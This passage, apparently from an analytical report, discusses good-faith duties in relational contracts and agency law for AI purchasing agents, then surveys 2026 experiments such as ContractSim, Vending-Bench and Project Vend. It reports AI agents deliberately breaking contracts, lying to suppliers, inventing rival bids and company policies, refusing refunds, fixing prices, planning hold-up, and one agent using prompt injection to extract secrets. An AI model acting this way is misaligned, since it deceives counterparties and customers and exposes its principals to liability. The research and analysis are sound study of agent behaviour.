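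English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, but judges have found one in some long-term relationships. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), an English company had given a Singapore company the right to distribute Manchester United fragrances under a short contract that they wrote without lawyers. The judge, George Leggatt, found that the English company had broken an implied duty of honesty by giving the distributor false information that it was likely to rely on. He said that some contracts, which he called "relational", may require communication and cooperation that the parties take for granted and don't write down. His examples included franchises and long-term distribution agreements.

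In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), people who ran local post offices in Britain sued the Post Office, which had held them responsible for shortfalls that appeared in its accounting software. The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that their contracts were relational and included a duty of good faith. He listed nine typical features of such contracts, including a long duration, mutual trust, a substantial investment by one or both sides, and aims that the parties couldn't set out in full. The only essential feature was that no express term ruled out the duty.

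The running case has several of these features, since the supplier has served the manufacturer for years and makes parts to fit its machines. If an English court found the contract relational, the manufacturer would have to deal honestly with the supplier while the contract lasted, and an agent that lied about next year's orders could put the manufacturer in breach. But the court would be unlikely to make the manufacturer renew. English judges have also refused to enforce a bare promise to negotiate in good faith, because each side is free to pursue its own interests.

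### The case for enforcing only what the parties wrote

Many lawyers object to adding such duties to contracts between firms. The American scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argued in 2003 that courts should generally keep to the wording of these contracts, because firms can write what they want and evidence about context makes lawsuits expensive. In 2016 the English appeal judge Martin Moore-Bick warned that parties might use a general principle of good faith to undermine the terms they had agreed as often as to support them. The grain and cotton merchants' tribunals that Bernstein studied also kept to the written terms.

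Leggatt answered that the implied duty comes from what the parties must have intended, so a judge who recognises it is still giving effect to their agreement. Parties who don't want the duty can exclude it, as *Bates* confirms. Drafting costs also limit what firms can be expected to write down.

An agent can read its mandate in context whichever side is right about how courts should read contracts. A judge has to choose between the accounts of two firms that each have a reason to misremember what they understood, and the wording limits what either can plausibly claim. The manager is supposed to be on the same side as her employer, and she can ask what the instruction meant. Courts that read contracts strictly also leave more of the relationship to informal understandings, so the manufacturer has more reason to want an agent that looks after those understandings.

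### Applying the rules to AI agents

An AI agent with the same instruction faces the same problem of interpretation. Kolt gives the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform with a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the target customers or the acceptable methods, so the agent has to use its discretion, as a person would. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on people's values when the stated objectives are incomplete. AI companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these aims leave out loyalty to the principal and disclosure to third parties, both of which agency law requires.

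Scholars disagree about how far agency law should apply to AI agents. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for applying it and updating it step by step, because nobody can foresee enough to design a new framework from scratch. Desai and Riedl think applying the law directly to software is a mistake. They would use it to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and let engineers work out how. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience at all.

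The test of a reasonable reading seems to survive these objections better than the penalties do. A developer can train an AI agent to ask what a reasonable buyer with the same information would think the manufacturer wants, whether or not the agent has any legal status. The penalties work only if the agent has something to lose. A human agent who exceeds her authority may forfeit pay or owe damages, and one who disappoints her principal may be dismissed. Nobody can sue an AI agent or withhold its wages, and although the manufacturer can stop using it, it has no career to protect. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring or enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

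The manufacturer will therefore tend to bear the loss from a bad reading, unless the agent's provider has agreed to cover it. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms already do. The manufacturer also can't count on escaping a bad deal by blaming the software. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

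It is also unclear what an AI agent has notice of. Kolt points out that researchers are still working out how to tell what such a system "knows", let alone what it should know. One workable rule would treat a purchasing agent as having notice of every record the manufacturer lets it open. This would demand more of the agent than of the manager, since the agent can read ten years of orders in minutes. The rule becomes harder to apply if the agent divides the work among other agents, because it might hand the price negotiation to a copy of itself that has never seen the order history. Kolt notes that a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

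AI agents may be better than human agents at reporting to their principals. Desai and Riedl say that developers can require an AI agent to inform its principal and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent has plenty of room. This is plausible for a log of every offer, but less convincing for the agent's reasons, since AI systems have deceived people or strategically withheld information in research that Kolt cites. The manufacturer could be fairly sure of learning that its agent turned down a price of $200,000, but less sure of learning why.

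The reasons matter because the provider may have interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. Such an agent could excuse almost any higher price as the cost of keeping a good supplier, and the manufacturer would struggle to prove otherwise. An agent that claims to be protecting a relationship should therefore have to provide evidence, such as the dates of the rushed orders.

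If the provider were a human agent, the law would treat this fairly strictly. Consent to a conflict of interest counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts and the consent covers a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction. DeMott adds that a contract that creates an agency relationship can't remove the fiduciary duties by disclaiming them. But the parties can narrow the scope of those duties. Auction houses, for example, reserve the right to cancel a sale against the seller's wishes if they decide in good faith that they might be liable to the buyer. A provider could reserve similar discretion in its terms of service. The provider may not count as the manufacturer's agent at all, since, as *AI Agents are not ready* observes, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does.

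The supplier has an interest in knowing whom it is dealing with, though Riedl and Desai point out that computer science has paid little attention to third parties. A human agent who hides the principal's identity becomes a party to the contract herself, which gives her a good reason to reveal it. An AI agent has no money to back a deal, so it lacks that reason. A supplier deciding whether to rush an order also needs to know whose future business it would be earning. If the manufacturer's agent never says whom it is buying for, the manufacturer loses its claim to the supplier's goodwill.

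## Experiments in which AI agents negotiate and perform contracts

Court rulings on how a purchasing manager should have read her instructions don't predict how an AI agent will read the same ones, so researchers put language models into simulated markets and record what they do. Most of these experiments end when the models agree on a deal. A few from 2026 also have the models carry out the deal, which gives them the opportunity to break it.

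### A catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, the most detailed of these tests. One agent plays a customer with $200 to spend, and the other plays a caterer who makes pizza, pasta and soup. They have up to 50 rounds of messages to agree on a price for each dish, five weekly deliveries and six payments, and they can add other terms in plain English. They then perform the contract in alternating payment and delivery weeks, starting and ending with a payment. Once they agree on the contract, neither side can send messages, renegotiate, get a refund or sue.

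Six versions of the game differ in how much can go wrong. In the hardest two, ingredient prices change every week, the caterer may receive only half of what it paid for, and leftover stock can spoil. The customer sees none of this, only what the caterer delivers.

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customer and caterer in all nine pairings. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four easier versions, every pairing's contracts left both sides better off than no deal. But in one of the two highly uncertain versions, where the caterer had little money and the customer valued the food less, only three pairings' contracts did. A simple bargaining program, which opens with an ambitious demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches, could find mutually beneficial contracts even in that version.

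None of the contracts included a contingency clause, such as one that lets the caterer replace a pizza with four soups or make up a shortfall the following week. When Sajja and colleagues added a warning about default and suggested such clauses, the models wrote more of them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep. Macaulay's manufacturers also left out such clauses, but they could settle problems over the telephone, which the models in this game could not do.

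### Who broke the contract first

To study performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave each model a programmed partner that kept to the contract for as long as the model did. As customers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 27% of games, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. As caterers, Claude broke it first in 42%, Gemini in 16% and GPT in 29%.

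As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as a caterer, delivered food until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each first breach and classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the caterers'. Most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer came from poor planning. The models did not keep contracts more often when the contracts were easier to keep.

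The instructions partly explain this, because they told each model to maximise its own utility or profit and told customers that a payment could be $0. All the players knew that the game ended in week 11, so a customer gained nothing by making the last payment. A purely selfish player who reasoned back from that week would not have traded at all, yet the models playing customers met their obligations in 83% to 94% of the weeks before any breach by the caterer. The promises they did break were mostly the ones a selfish player would have been most tempted to break.

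Sajja and colleagues greatly reduced contract violations by adding one sentence to the prompt. In some games, they told the model to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead. In others, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated the current one. With these instructions, the models broke the contract in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games.

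They also earned less. With both kinds of guidance, customers' results fell towards those of a program that always complied unless its partner cheated, and caterers' results fell well below that program's. But the second sentence described a future that the game did not contain, because nothing was repeated and the score covered only the present contract.

A rough calculation shows how much that omission matters. Playing the customer, the compliant program ended with about $344 on average, counting the food at the customer's own valuation, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $366. A customer with no contract would have had $200. Cheating therefore gained GPT-5.6 Sol about $22, while another contract of the same kind would have been worth about $144. If cheating was certain to lose it the next contract, and it had no equally good caterer to turn to, it did better to pay whenever the chance of a next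 contract was above about 16%. The caterers' losses need another explanation, because they did worse than an equally honest program. To be safe, they may have spent too much on ingredients.

The experiment is useful to the manufacturer in the running case because it shows that a model's conduct can change sharply when its instructions mention future dealings. But the instructions didn't say how much those dealings were worth, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models weighed them sensibly. A model that honours every contract whenever someone mentions future dealings might pass up savings that the manufacturer ought to take.

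Sajja and colleagues also retold one of the highly uncertain versions as a hotel buying cleaning services and as a start-up buying computing power, with the same rules but sums of money 100 and 1,000 times larger. The models broke contracts in every version, but at different rates. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of catering games and 57% of computing games, averaged over both roles and three kinds of programmed partner. A manufacturer that tests an agent on orders for stationery may therefore learn little about how it will treat a supplier of machine parts.

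### Contracts that bind the agents

Nothing enforced the catering contracts, whereas *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* examines what happens when agents can bind themselves. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares and use a chip of the matching colour to enter each one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs help to reach the goal. A player can promise to use their own chips for some of the other's later moves, but can break that promise.

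Six models took part, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself. Without a contract, they failed to honour 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, though it includes cases in which a player had run out of chips.

In some games the players could also negotiate a contract before the first move. Some contracts were turned into code that transferred the promised chips automatically. Others stayed in plain language, and a separate model reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a plain-language one.

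The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but usually slightly too few for both players to finish, so the players still had to make further deals. Under the plain-language contract, they proposed fewer than half as many deals as under the coded one, and when they declined a deal, they nearly always cited the existing contract. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by refusing a supplier's request for help because the contract already settles what each side owes.

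Coded contracts solve only part of the manufacturer's problem. Software can hand over a chip when a player reaches a square, but it can't make a supplier willing to rush an order next winter. Most of the models also played each board only once under each kind of contract, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the explanation.

On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% on average and made no significant difference to the stronger player's score. The stronger player could have demanded much more. The study suggests that the models may have failed to work out how to use their advantage. If so, the weaker player benefited from the stronger player's poor bargaining, and a more capable model might demand more.

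### A supplier that invests in one customer

A supplier that makes parts to fit one customer's machines is exposed to hold-up. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models this problem in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else, so after the seller has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller will still accept.

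An option contract can protect a seller who adapts a unit for a buyer. Suppose the buyer can either buy at $15,000 or go without. It will buy only if the seller has adapted the unit, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. If the buyer can instead let the option lapse and make its own offer, the protection should disappear, because a selfish buyer will always do that. In a laboratory experiment with human pairs, published in 2011, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz found that people don't behave this way. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

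| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

Hoppe and Schmitz thought the renegotiable option worked among people because it gave them a reference point for what each side was entitled to, but the models didn't treat it as one. When Yao and colleagues told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit, none offered more than $1,000 for it. The sellers had predicted this and kept their $8,000.

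Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit in a second experiment, and the sellers invested in exactly the same cases, so the instruction was not the cause. The models weren't simply repeating a textbook answer either, because no seller adapted when given new numbers under which the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted unit.

The agents made no error, since each pair met only once, the rules stated every payoff, and a buyer would have gained nothing by paying more. But each time the seller held back, the two sides together lost $4,000 that many human pairs earned. The people seem to have followed a habit from ordinary business, where treating a partner that way is usually unwise. If the manufacturer and its supplier both send agents like these, and neither agent has reason to consider later orders, the supplier may stop making parts to fit the manufacturer's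 machines.

Yao and colleagues recommend an option that rules out renegotiation, if the two firms can commit to that. This could work for a large investment with a known price, but it would be hard to draw up an option on favours that nobody can list in advance. They add that renegotiable contracts might become useful again where the parties deal repeatedly or have reputations to protect, but they did not test this.

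### Dishonest experts and customers who look at the price

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, let agents meet more than once. Four experts compete for four customers, and GPT-5.1 plays them all. As with car repairs, the expert knows what is wrong and the customer doesn't. Half the problems are small and half are big. A cheap treatment fixes only the small ones, and an expensive treatment fixes both. An expert can therefore leave a big problem unsolved by giving the cheap treatment, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

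When the market lasted a single round and had no rules against fraud, most customers didn't buy. Repeating it for 16 rounds led the experts to cut their prices and most customers to start buying, but it didn't make the experts honest. Experts with no stated objective still planned to undertreat nearly every big problem, much like those instructed to maximise their own payoff.

The customers gave the experts little reason to change, because they chose mainly by price and kept buying from experts who had cheated them. In half the markets, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next, but this private reputation had small and inconsistent effects. Among experts with no stated objective, it reduced the undertreatment of big problems from nearly 100% to 87%, and customers' incomes rose. When experts were instructed to pursue their own payoff, being recognisable did not make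 them noticeably more honest, and customers' incomes fell by about two-thirds. In an earlier human experiment with almost the same design, reputation also had only a small effect, reducing undertreatment from 73% to 64%.

A purchasing agent that takes the cheapest quote every month behaves like these customers, and gives its suppliers as little reason to be helpful.

Experts instructed to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise their combined payoff, almost never undertreated anyone. But the experts who maximised the combined payoff set their prices so low that they lost money on average when there were no rules against fraud. Without such rules, the fair experts earned much less than experts with no stated objective, who averaged about 2 units a round. When customers could check which treatment they had received, the fair experts earned slightly more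 than the others.

Neither instruction describes what the manufacturer wants, since an agent that maximised both firms' combined profits could give away its principal's money, as those experts did. Erlei and Meub's market also offered little relational value, because customers who shop by price don't reward honesty and everyone knew the sixteenth round was the last. The instructions also reminded experts in these markets that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem, which may have encouraged the fraud.

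### Whose words the agent follows

All of these researchers wrote the agents' instructions themselves. In the experimental market run by Imas, Lee and Misra, ordinary participants wrote them, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated face to face, even though software was doing the negotiating. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how the agent fared, although the agent had no information about either. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of that seen when people negotiated in person.

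Two buyers at the manufacturer could therefore value a supplier equally and still send it agents that behave quite differently. A firm could check for this with little effort by running both buyers' instructions against the same simulated supplier before either agent contacts a real one.

The choice of model matters too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study in which buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally capable. In one example, a user hoped to spend $500 on a phone, and the agent agreed to pay $900. That example involved an older generation of models, but a principal can hardly trust an agent that ignores a stated budget to respect unstated wishes.

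### Warm agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the large negotiation competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which one agent used prompt injection to extract its opponents' secrets. In the competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. They earned credit both for the terms they won and for their counterparties' subjective value, which is how the other side felt afterwards. Curhan and colleagues had used the same measure to predict how well pairs of people do when they negotiate a second time.

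Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and an effort to understand the other side. Warm agents left their counterparties more satisfied and reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue against another, warm agents also earned more overall. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more.

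Part of that last difference may arise because the warm agents closed deals that colder agents would have lost. Any such deals were probably less valuable, which would lower the warm agents' average. The difference therefore doesn't show that a friendly tone costs the manufacturer money on every order.

The ratings came from other AI agents, but they may be some guide to how a supplier's staff would feel. Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between them and ratings from people who had negotiated against the same agents. The competition scored each negotiation on its own, so it did not test whether a satisfied counterparty would do anything for the other side later. An agent can also be warm without caring about the relationship, for example by using kind words to threaten to leave a supplier.

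### What a direct test would need

In the catering, hold-up and expert-market games, agents know when the game ends and what each outcome is worth to them. Such games can test whether an agent keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, but not whether it would notice something valuable that its principal left out, because the instructions are complete. The manufacturer's squeeze also breaks no written promise, so an agent that honours every catering contract could still make a legal threat that loses the manufacturer years of favours. An agent that cheats a programmed caterer might also treat a real supplier with care.

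A direct test could use the earlier example, with a program playing the supplier. The experimenter tells the agent to "renew at the lowest price" and gives it access to the manufacturer's files. Threatening to leave the supplier saves $60,000 but ends favours worth $10,000 a month. Dealings have a 95% chance of continuing each month, so no one knows which order will be the last. The experimenter varies the contents of the files and the instruction, and scores the agent on what the manufacturer gains over the whole period.

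| What the files show | What the instruction adds | Better choice for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular favours, more orders planned | Nothing | Leave the $60,000 |
| Regular favours, supplier closing after this order | Nothing | Take it |
| No favours | Nothing | Take it |
| Regular favours, more orders planned | The favours are worth $10,000 a month | Leave it |

An agent that is always gentle fails the two middle cases, and one that always pushes for the most it can get fails the first and last. An agent that passes every case except the first can weigh a relationship once someone has stated its value, but doesn't recognize that value on its own. ContractSim's sentence about future contracts comes closest to the last case, but it gives no figure. None of these experiments includes the first case.

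The favours should be hard to spot, as they would be in a real firm, where they would be scattered among thousands of emails about other things. A file labelled "supplier goodwill" would reveal the answer. The agent should also be able to ask the manufacturer what it wants, with a short delay, because asking may be the best move when the records are unclear. Some of the simulated manufacturers should reply that they know about the favours and want the money anyway.

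The test should cover several trades, because Claude Opus 5's conduct changed so much between catering and computing. It also needs human buyers working from the same files. Experienced purchasing managers might miss the favours in half their attempts, and without that comparison a model that did the same would look careless.

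## AI agents running businesses and making deals

In the catering and hold-up games, each agent dealt with one partner, and its instructions stated what every outcome was worth. An agent that runs a whole business has to find suppliers, answer customers and decide for itself whom to treat well. The company Andon Labs tests AI models by putting them in charge of shops, both simulated and real.

### A year with a vending machine

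Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make money. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, honest ones may deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

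The first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), mostly tested whether a model could keep track of what it was doing. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and sent a formal notice that the business was closing. Newer models rarely lose track like this, so their runs show more about how they treat other people.

The agent has a very narrow mandate. Under its prompt, it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year, and "unrealized potential profits" don't count. A supplier's willingness to do favours next year is an unrealized profit of this kind. For at least some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise the balance.

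Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model ended the year with $8,018 on average. Claude World, summarising the company's report, says that the model avoided paying refunds and listed this among its successes because it had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". It won a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. But it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited made-up quotes from rival suppliers.

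Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 running alone in the vending machine test in July, a record at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article mistakenly attributes the $11,182 to the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 made about $7,000 in that version, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. Opus 5 ignored refund requests but didn't falsely promise refunds.

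Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. The count is a doubtful measure of how these models would treat a supplier, because at least some of the agreements fixed prices, and customers gain when a cartel member breaks one. Opus 5 also didn't win the game, even though it broke more agreements than the other two.

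### Later models, and one that didn't lie

Andon Labs kept testing new models through the autumn. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, such as the prices that models often misremember.

| Model | Average balance, running alone | Conduct reported |
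|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | False claims to suppliers, refunds avoided, price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | False claims to suppliers, refunds refused, no collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and rivals, most refunds refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, complaints ignored, price cartels |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
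| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

GPT-6 Astra, the model that didn't lie, earned the most. Its runs show that a capable agent can pursue profit without deceiving its suppliers. They don't show that honesty increased its earnings, because it may just be better at business. Andon Labs found that the best models worked steadily all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

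Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers about the prices it had been paying. On day 200 of one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts "for months", although it had bought from that distributor for only about three weeks. On day 6 of another run, it asked its supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the lower prices it had requested, and the competitor matched them.

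Results from two other Claude models suggest that this conduct can change from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, of the kinds of misconduct seen in earlier models, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often. Fear of the consequences seemed to hold it back more than ethics did. It also earned less. One possible reason, unrelated to honesty, is that at its highest effort setting it reasoned at such length that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

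Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that some of the old tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. This is a form of hold-up in which the agent creates the dependence it plans to exploit.

### Whether lost goodwill costs anything

Andon Labs says that sales in the simulation depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but doesn't mention the machine's reputation. If the simulation doesn't account for reputation in some other way, a customer who never gets her money back is as likely as anyone to buy a drink the following week.

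In a real shop, a customer who is refused a refund might not come back. Suppose she buys one drink a week, the shop makes $1 on each, and she asks for a $3 refund. At a continuation factor of 0.95 a week, her future purchases are worth $19 to the shop, so refusing the refund loses money if it has more than about a 16% chance of driving her away. In the simulation that chance is apparently zero, so an agent that refuses every refund is maximising exactly the objective it was given, as we would expect from the theorems on omitted goals.

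The suppliers are more complicated because they do respond to talk of a relationship. One of them gave Opus 4.6 a 40% discount for loyalty that didn't exist. A real wholesaler could look up the orders and see that this customer bought little. The simulated one apparently didn't, so the agent could be rewarded for a long relationship it didn't have. If a developer used scores like these in training, a purchasing agent could learn to fake loyalty, which would be a very bad lesson.

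Trusting people costs money in the simulation. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 did poorly because it had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", and in one case paid a supplier before it had the details of its order. That is realistic for business with strangers. But if the simulation penalises agents for misplacing trust and not for breaking it, its scores will favour suspicious agents over ones that judge well whom to rely on.

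None of this fully excuses the agents. They never saw the formula for sales, and the prompt described the job as managing a machine for a company. When Opus 5.5 lied on day 6, it had almost a full year of business ahead and no obvious way to know that the lie would have no bad consequences for it. An agent with the same instruction at a real firm would have about the same information. It might act differently if it believed the people were real, since a model that suspects it is in a game may treat bluffing as part of the game. The prompt's emphasis on the final balance may encourage that.

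The year also has a fixed end, as the catering game did, so by December agents have no financial reason to maintain supplier relationships. Andon Labs could easily end the run at a random date, make customers remember how the agent treated them, and let suppliers check their own records and share what they find. If agents still refused refunds after that, they would be losing their own money, and the result would be much more worrying.

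### Profit as an instruction

Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a similar simulation that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked on with Andon Labs. They tested 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1. Each agent began with $500 and a few chips and sodas, and had a year to maximise profit. Some agents ran their machines alone, while others competed in groups of four and could email their rivals. The researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it.

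Jung and Soltes found a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Agents told customers that defects were normal variation in the product, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three competitors formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, based on the agents' recorded reasoning. The study extends the finding to many more models, but it isn't fully independent of Andon Labs' own tests, because it uses the same setting and presumably misses some of the same things.

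The agents paid a fee for the text they generated, so thinking cost them money. At first they weighed each refund request carefully, but later they dismissed most of them outright, often without reading them properly, because considering a $3 complaint wasn't worth the expense. In purchasing, this incentive makes relational value especially easy to overlook. The evidence that a supplier has done the manufacturer favours lies in years of old emails, and an agent that pays for every page it reads has a reason not to read them.

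Other experiments changed the instructions but not the task. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had agents set prices in competing firms. Agents instructed only to maximise profit had an average profit gain of 0.202, on a scale where 0 normally means ordinary competition and 1 a perfect cartel. When they were also instructed to avoid collusion, the gain fell to 0.000 and the average price fell from $1.55 to $1.47. In the catering games, one added sentence had reduced broken contracts about as sharply.

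The wording of a goal can also affect an agent's judgment before it acts. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) put models in a corporate role with competing objectives and ran 3,600 trials. Under a profit mandate, the models acknowledged the risks of a doubtful course of action but reasoned their way to permitting it. The study likens this to motivated reasoning in people, who reach the conclusion they want and still feel objective. An agent told to "renew at the lowest price" might mention the supplier's rushed orders in its report but find a reason to disregard them.

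These results suggest that a manufacturer should change its instructions before it looks for a different model. But a supplier relationship is harder to protect with instructions than collusion and fraud are to forbid, because collusion and fraud have names and everyone agrees that they are wrong. An instruction like "Don't push a good supplier too hard" leaves the agent to decide which suppliers are good and how hard is too hard.

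Replacing profit with another single number doesn't solve the problem. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy of coffee firms. Two roasters, both run by GPT-6 Astra and both given a revenue target, sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, but neither was better off. GPT-6 Astra was the model that never lied in the vending tests, so a model's honesty under one target is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

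The other side's conduct also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roastery, GPT-6 Astra proposed a similar exchange on the first day, and Sonnet refused, saying the revenue would have "no real economic substance." Sonnet refused in all three of its runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most of theirs. A supplier's scrupulous agent may therefore protect a manufacturer from its own badly instructed agent, though the manufacturer can hardly count on that.

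### The shop that gave things away

Project Vend, run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, produced the opposite failure. In 2025 the two companies let a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop with real goods and customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, who could message the agent directly and soon found it easy to persuade.

By Anthropic's account, Claudius handed out discount codes to people who asked, let some reduce their prices after the sale, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to employees, who made up almost all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would stop, but it resumed the discounts within days. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks it could have bought for $15. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes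 that the shop had lost money by the end of the month.

Claudius gave discounts to anyone who asked, whether or not they had bought anything before or were likely to again, and its customers learned that asking was worthwhile. An employee who paid full price without complaint got nothing for it. So Claudius was not overvaluing relationships. A manufacturer that wants its agent to look after a supplier shouldn't take the agent's friendliness as a sign that it is doing so.

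For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, including records of customers, stock and costs. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a figure. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve generous treatment. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* covers the same changes. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

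Anthropic concluded that routine procedures had helped the shop more than the chief executive had. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and the shop gave three times as many refunds as before and twice as much store credit. A manager built on a similar model probably shares the weaknesses of the agent it supervises, so a manufacturer worried about its purchasing agent's judgment can't rely on a second AI agent to correct it. Requiring the purchasing agent to check the order history before making any threat would be closer to what worked in the shop.

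A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did worse. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Blockworks reports Anthropic's suggestion that the agent's context window, the text it can consider at one time, may have filled up. If so, the agent lost track of its instructions as the conversations grew, and the same could happen to an agent managing a long relationship, which consists mostly of conversations.

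The office machine has since improved. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Results were worse in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models invent real businesses and try to make a profit. The early ventures on its page had between zero and four sales each, and all had lost money. A model that turns $500 into $15,000 in a simulation may still struggle to find real customers.

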